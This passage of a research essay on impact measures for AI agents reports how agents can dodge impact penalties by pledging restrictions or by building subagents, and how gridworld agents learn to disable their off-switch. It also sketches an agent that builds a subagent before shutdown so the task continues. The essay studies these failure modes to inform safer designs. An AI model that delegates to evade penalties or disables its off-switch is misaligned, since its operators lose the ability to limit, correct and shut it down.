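A reader of the second post replied that the result depends on who calculates the penalty. If a program outside the agent calculates it as if the agent were unrestricted, the agent gains nothing from the block. If the program accounts for restrictions, the agent has to report them, and could then promise always to follow the lowest-penalty way of doing its task. If the program accepted this promise, it would leave every high-penalty action out of its calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty.

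However, a program that ignored all restrictions would overestimate what a damaged agent could do. The reader also mentioned an agent that breaks its own legs, and the program would still treat this agent as able to walk. The designer would have to distinguish restrictions the agent adopts to reduce its penalty from real damage.

### Handing the work to a second agent

More drastically, the agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to do the task. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong showed that this defeats any deviation measure under the simple stepwise baseline. Once the subagent exists, the first agent takes the no-op at every step. The current state and the baseline state are then identical, so in a deterministic environment the deviation is 0, whatever the subagent does. The subagent only has to ensure that the first agent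 can always take the no-op.

The inaction baseline doesn't fail in this way, because it uses a comparison world in which the first agent never acted and so there is no subagent. Krakovna had pointed out to Armstrong that the problem depends on the baseline as well as on the deviation measure. Under the inaction baseline, it depends on whether the measure is what Armstrong calls "indexical", meaning that it refers to the agent itself.

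An agent gains nothing by delegating when the penalty measures changes to a list of facts about the world, because such a list is not indexical. If a subagent drains a lake, the water level departs from the baseline by as much as if the first agent had drained it. Attainable utility is indexical because it measures what one particular agent, the first one, could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), Armstrong's summary of his results, concludes that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than an indexical penalty would otherwise allow, but not weaker.

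For example, suppose there is one auxiliary goal, on which the first agent could earn 5 points in the baseline world. It builds a subagent that could earn 50, and programs the subagent to stop the first agent from ever earning more than 5. The deviation is |5 − 5| = 0, although the two agents together are now far more capable.

If the subagent breaks a vase that the first agent would have needed for its goal, the first agent can earn only 0 points and the deviation is 5. The subagent can restrict the first agent, but it can't restore the option of a whole vase after breaking it.

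Armstrong therefore thought that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility more than that of relative reachability. Attainable utility is meant to limit an agent's power, and a subagent mostly defeats that aim. Relative reachability is meant to ensure that the agent can still reach many states, and a subagent doesn't get around that requirement. Strictly, the result depends on whether the penalty counts losses, gains or both, not on which measure it uses.

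### Whether rollouts prevent delegation

A commenter on the post about stepwise inaction objected that the stepwise baseline should be judged only with inaction rollouts, since without them it misses all delayed effects. With rollouts, the baseline compares the future after the agent builds the subagent with the future after it does nothing at that step, and only the first includes the subagent's actions.

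In the case under discussion, even rollouts didn't detect the subagent, because the auxiliary goal rewarded only the first agent for pressing the red button and the subagent went only to the blue one. The commenter suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one that existed before the subagent. If nothing else in the world changes, this goal is achieved if and only if the agent builds the subagent, so building it is penalized.

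The reply was that penalizing the agent for building a subagent isn't enough unless that penalty is larger than the one for doing the task without a subagent. A designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent does something useful, and building a subagent may be the useful action with the lowest penalty.

The winding road shows how an agent could gain by delegating. Suppose a trip earns 50 points and has 30 bends, and the agent loses 1 point for steering round each bend because a no-op would crash the car. If the agent drives, it ends with 20 points. If it builds a subagent to drive, losing 8 points, and then does nothing itself, it ends with 42. The commenter who had defended rollouts accepted that the winding-road problem could make delegation worthwhile, and saw the problem as a general fault in rollouts that needed fixing.

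Rollouts change what the penalty covers. The first agent takes only no-ops after building the subagent, so the stepwise baseline effectively becomes an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. The penalty then limits what the subagent actually does instead of what the first agent could do. In the button example, it would discourage the subagent from pressing the red button but not from gaining the ability to teleport to it.

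If the penalty compared the agent's actions with the simple trained policy that Turner suggested under Vika's post, steering to stay on the road would no longer be penalized, so the agent would have one less reason to delegate. But the agent could still build a subagent and then follow the simple policy exactly. From then on, its actions would match the comparison policy at every step, as its no-ops did before.

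### Staying switched on

Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that would accept shutdown but not shut itself down. An agent that shuts itself down loses the ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, so even a penalty that counts only losses discourages this. Disabling the off-switch, like hiding from the operators, increases that ability, so only a penalty that counts gains discourages it.

The agent has a reason to disable the switch even when it earns its task reward only once, because it needs to keep running to finish its task. This incentive is separate from the one that a continuing task reward creates.

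Turner and colleagues tested shutdown avoidance in their off-switch gridworld. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within the first two steps, which is too little time to reach its goal. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal gives a hidden score of −1, while leaving the switch alone gives 0, so the best agent fails its task.

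Krakovna and colleagues tested all eight of their deviation measures in the same type of environment, using the starting-state and inaction baselines. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their implementation of rollouts required a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic. The table shows the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Changes the penalty counts | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
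|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |
| Starting state | Losses only | Not tested | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction | All | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction | Losses only | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | All | Leaves it alone | Not tested |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses only | Disables the switch | Not tested |
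| Stepwise, without rollouts | All | Disables the switch | Not tested |

In both studies, an agent with the inaction baseline leaves the switch alone only if the penalty counts gains. In the study by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch even at the best value of β. The agent in the last row fails because, after a single no-op, it still has time to disable the switch at the next step.

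In the study by Krakovna and colleagues, agents given the unreachability penalty did not disable the switch with either baseline, even though this penalty doesn't count gains. This is probably because an agent that has disabled the switch can't return to a state where the switch works.

### Why the starting-state results differ

The two studies reach different conclusions about the starting-state baseline. In the gridworld that Turner and colleagues used, the agent can still disable the switch at the start, so its auxiliary goals have high values in the baseline state. The program compares these values with those at step 9, which are similar if the agent has disabled the switch and is still running, but 0 if it has done nothing and is off. This penalty therefore discourages the agent from accepting shutdown.

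Turner gave the same explanation in the comments on Vika's post, when a reader suggested comparing the outcome of each action with the current state. With that comparison, a running agent that could avoid shutdown would receive a large penalty for allowing it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The agent can then never return to the starting state, which increases the deviation measured by their penalty at every later step. If the agent accepts shutdown, the episode ends, and the penalties probably end too. Their formula also had no rollouts under this baseline, so it didn't account for a later time when the agent would be off.

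The weight of the penalty may also explain part of the difference. Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67, but their starting-state agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β, trying values up to 300. If disabling the switch adds 0.5 to the deviation on each of six steps before the agent earns 50 points at the goal, any β above about 17 makes disabling it a bad choice. Three of their eight values were higher than that. Neither study varied the weight, the rollouts and the treatment of shutdown one at a time under this baseline, so their separate effects remain unknown.

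A large weight also makes this test easy to pass. The desired behavior is to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal, and an agent whose penalty is too large for it to do anything will behave the same way. This doubt applies less to the full method that Turner and colleagues proposed, because with the same weight it completed its task in their other four gridworlds.

Krakovna and colleagues' result about gains and losses also depends on how the program represents shutdown. They note that it doesn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They also warn that counting gains as well as losses can prevent a larger number of desirable changes than counting only losses.

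Even a penalty that counts gains could fail if the agent can delegate. Suppose the operators will switch off the agent at noon, and it builds a subagent at eleven. The inaction baseline compares this with a world where the agent did nothing. The agent is off after noon in both worlds, so its auxiliary goals are worth 0 in both and the deviation is 0, while the subagent can keep working on the task. The off-switch gridworlds contained only one agent, so they don't test this case.
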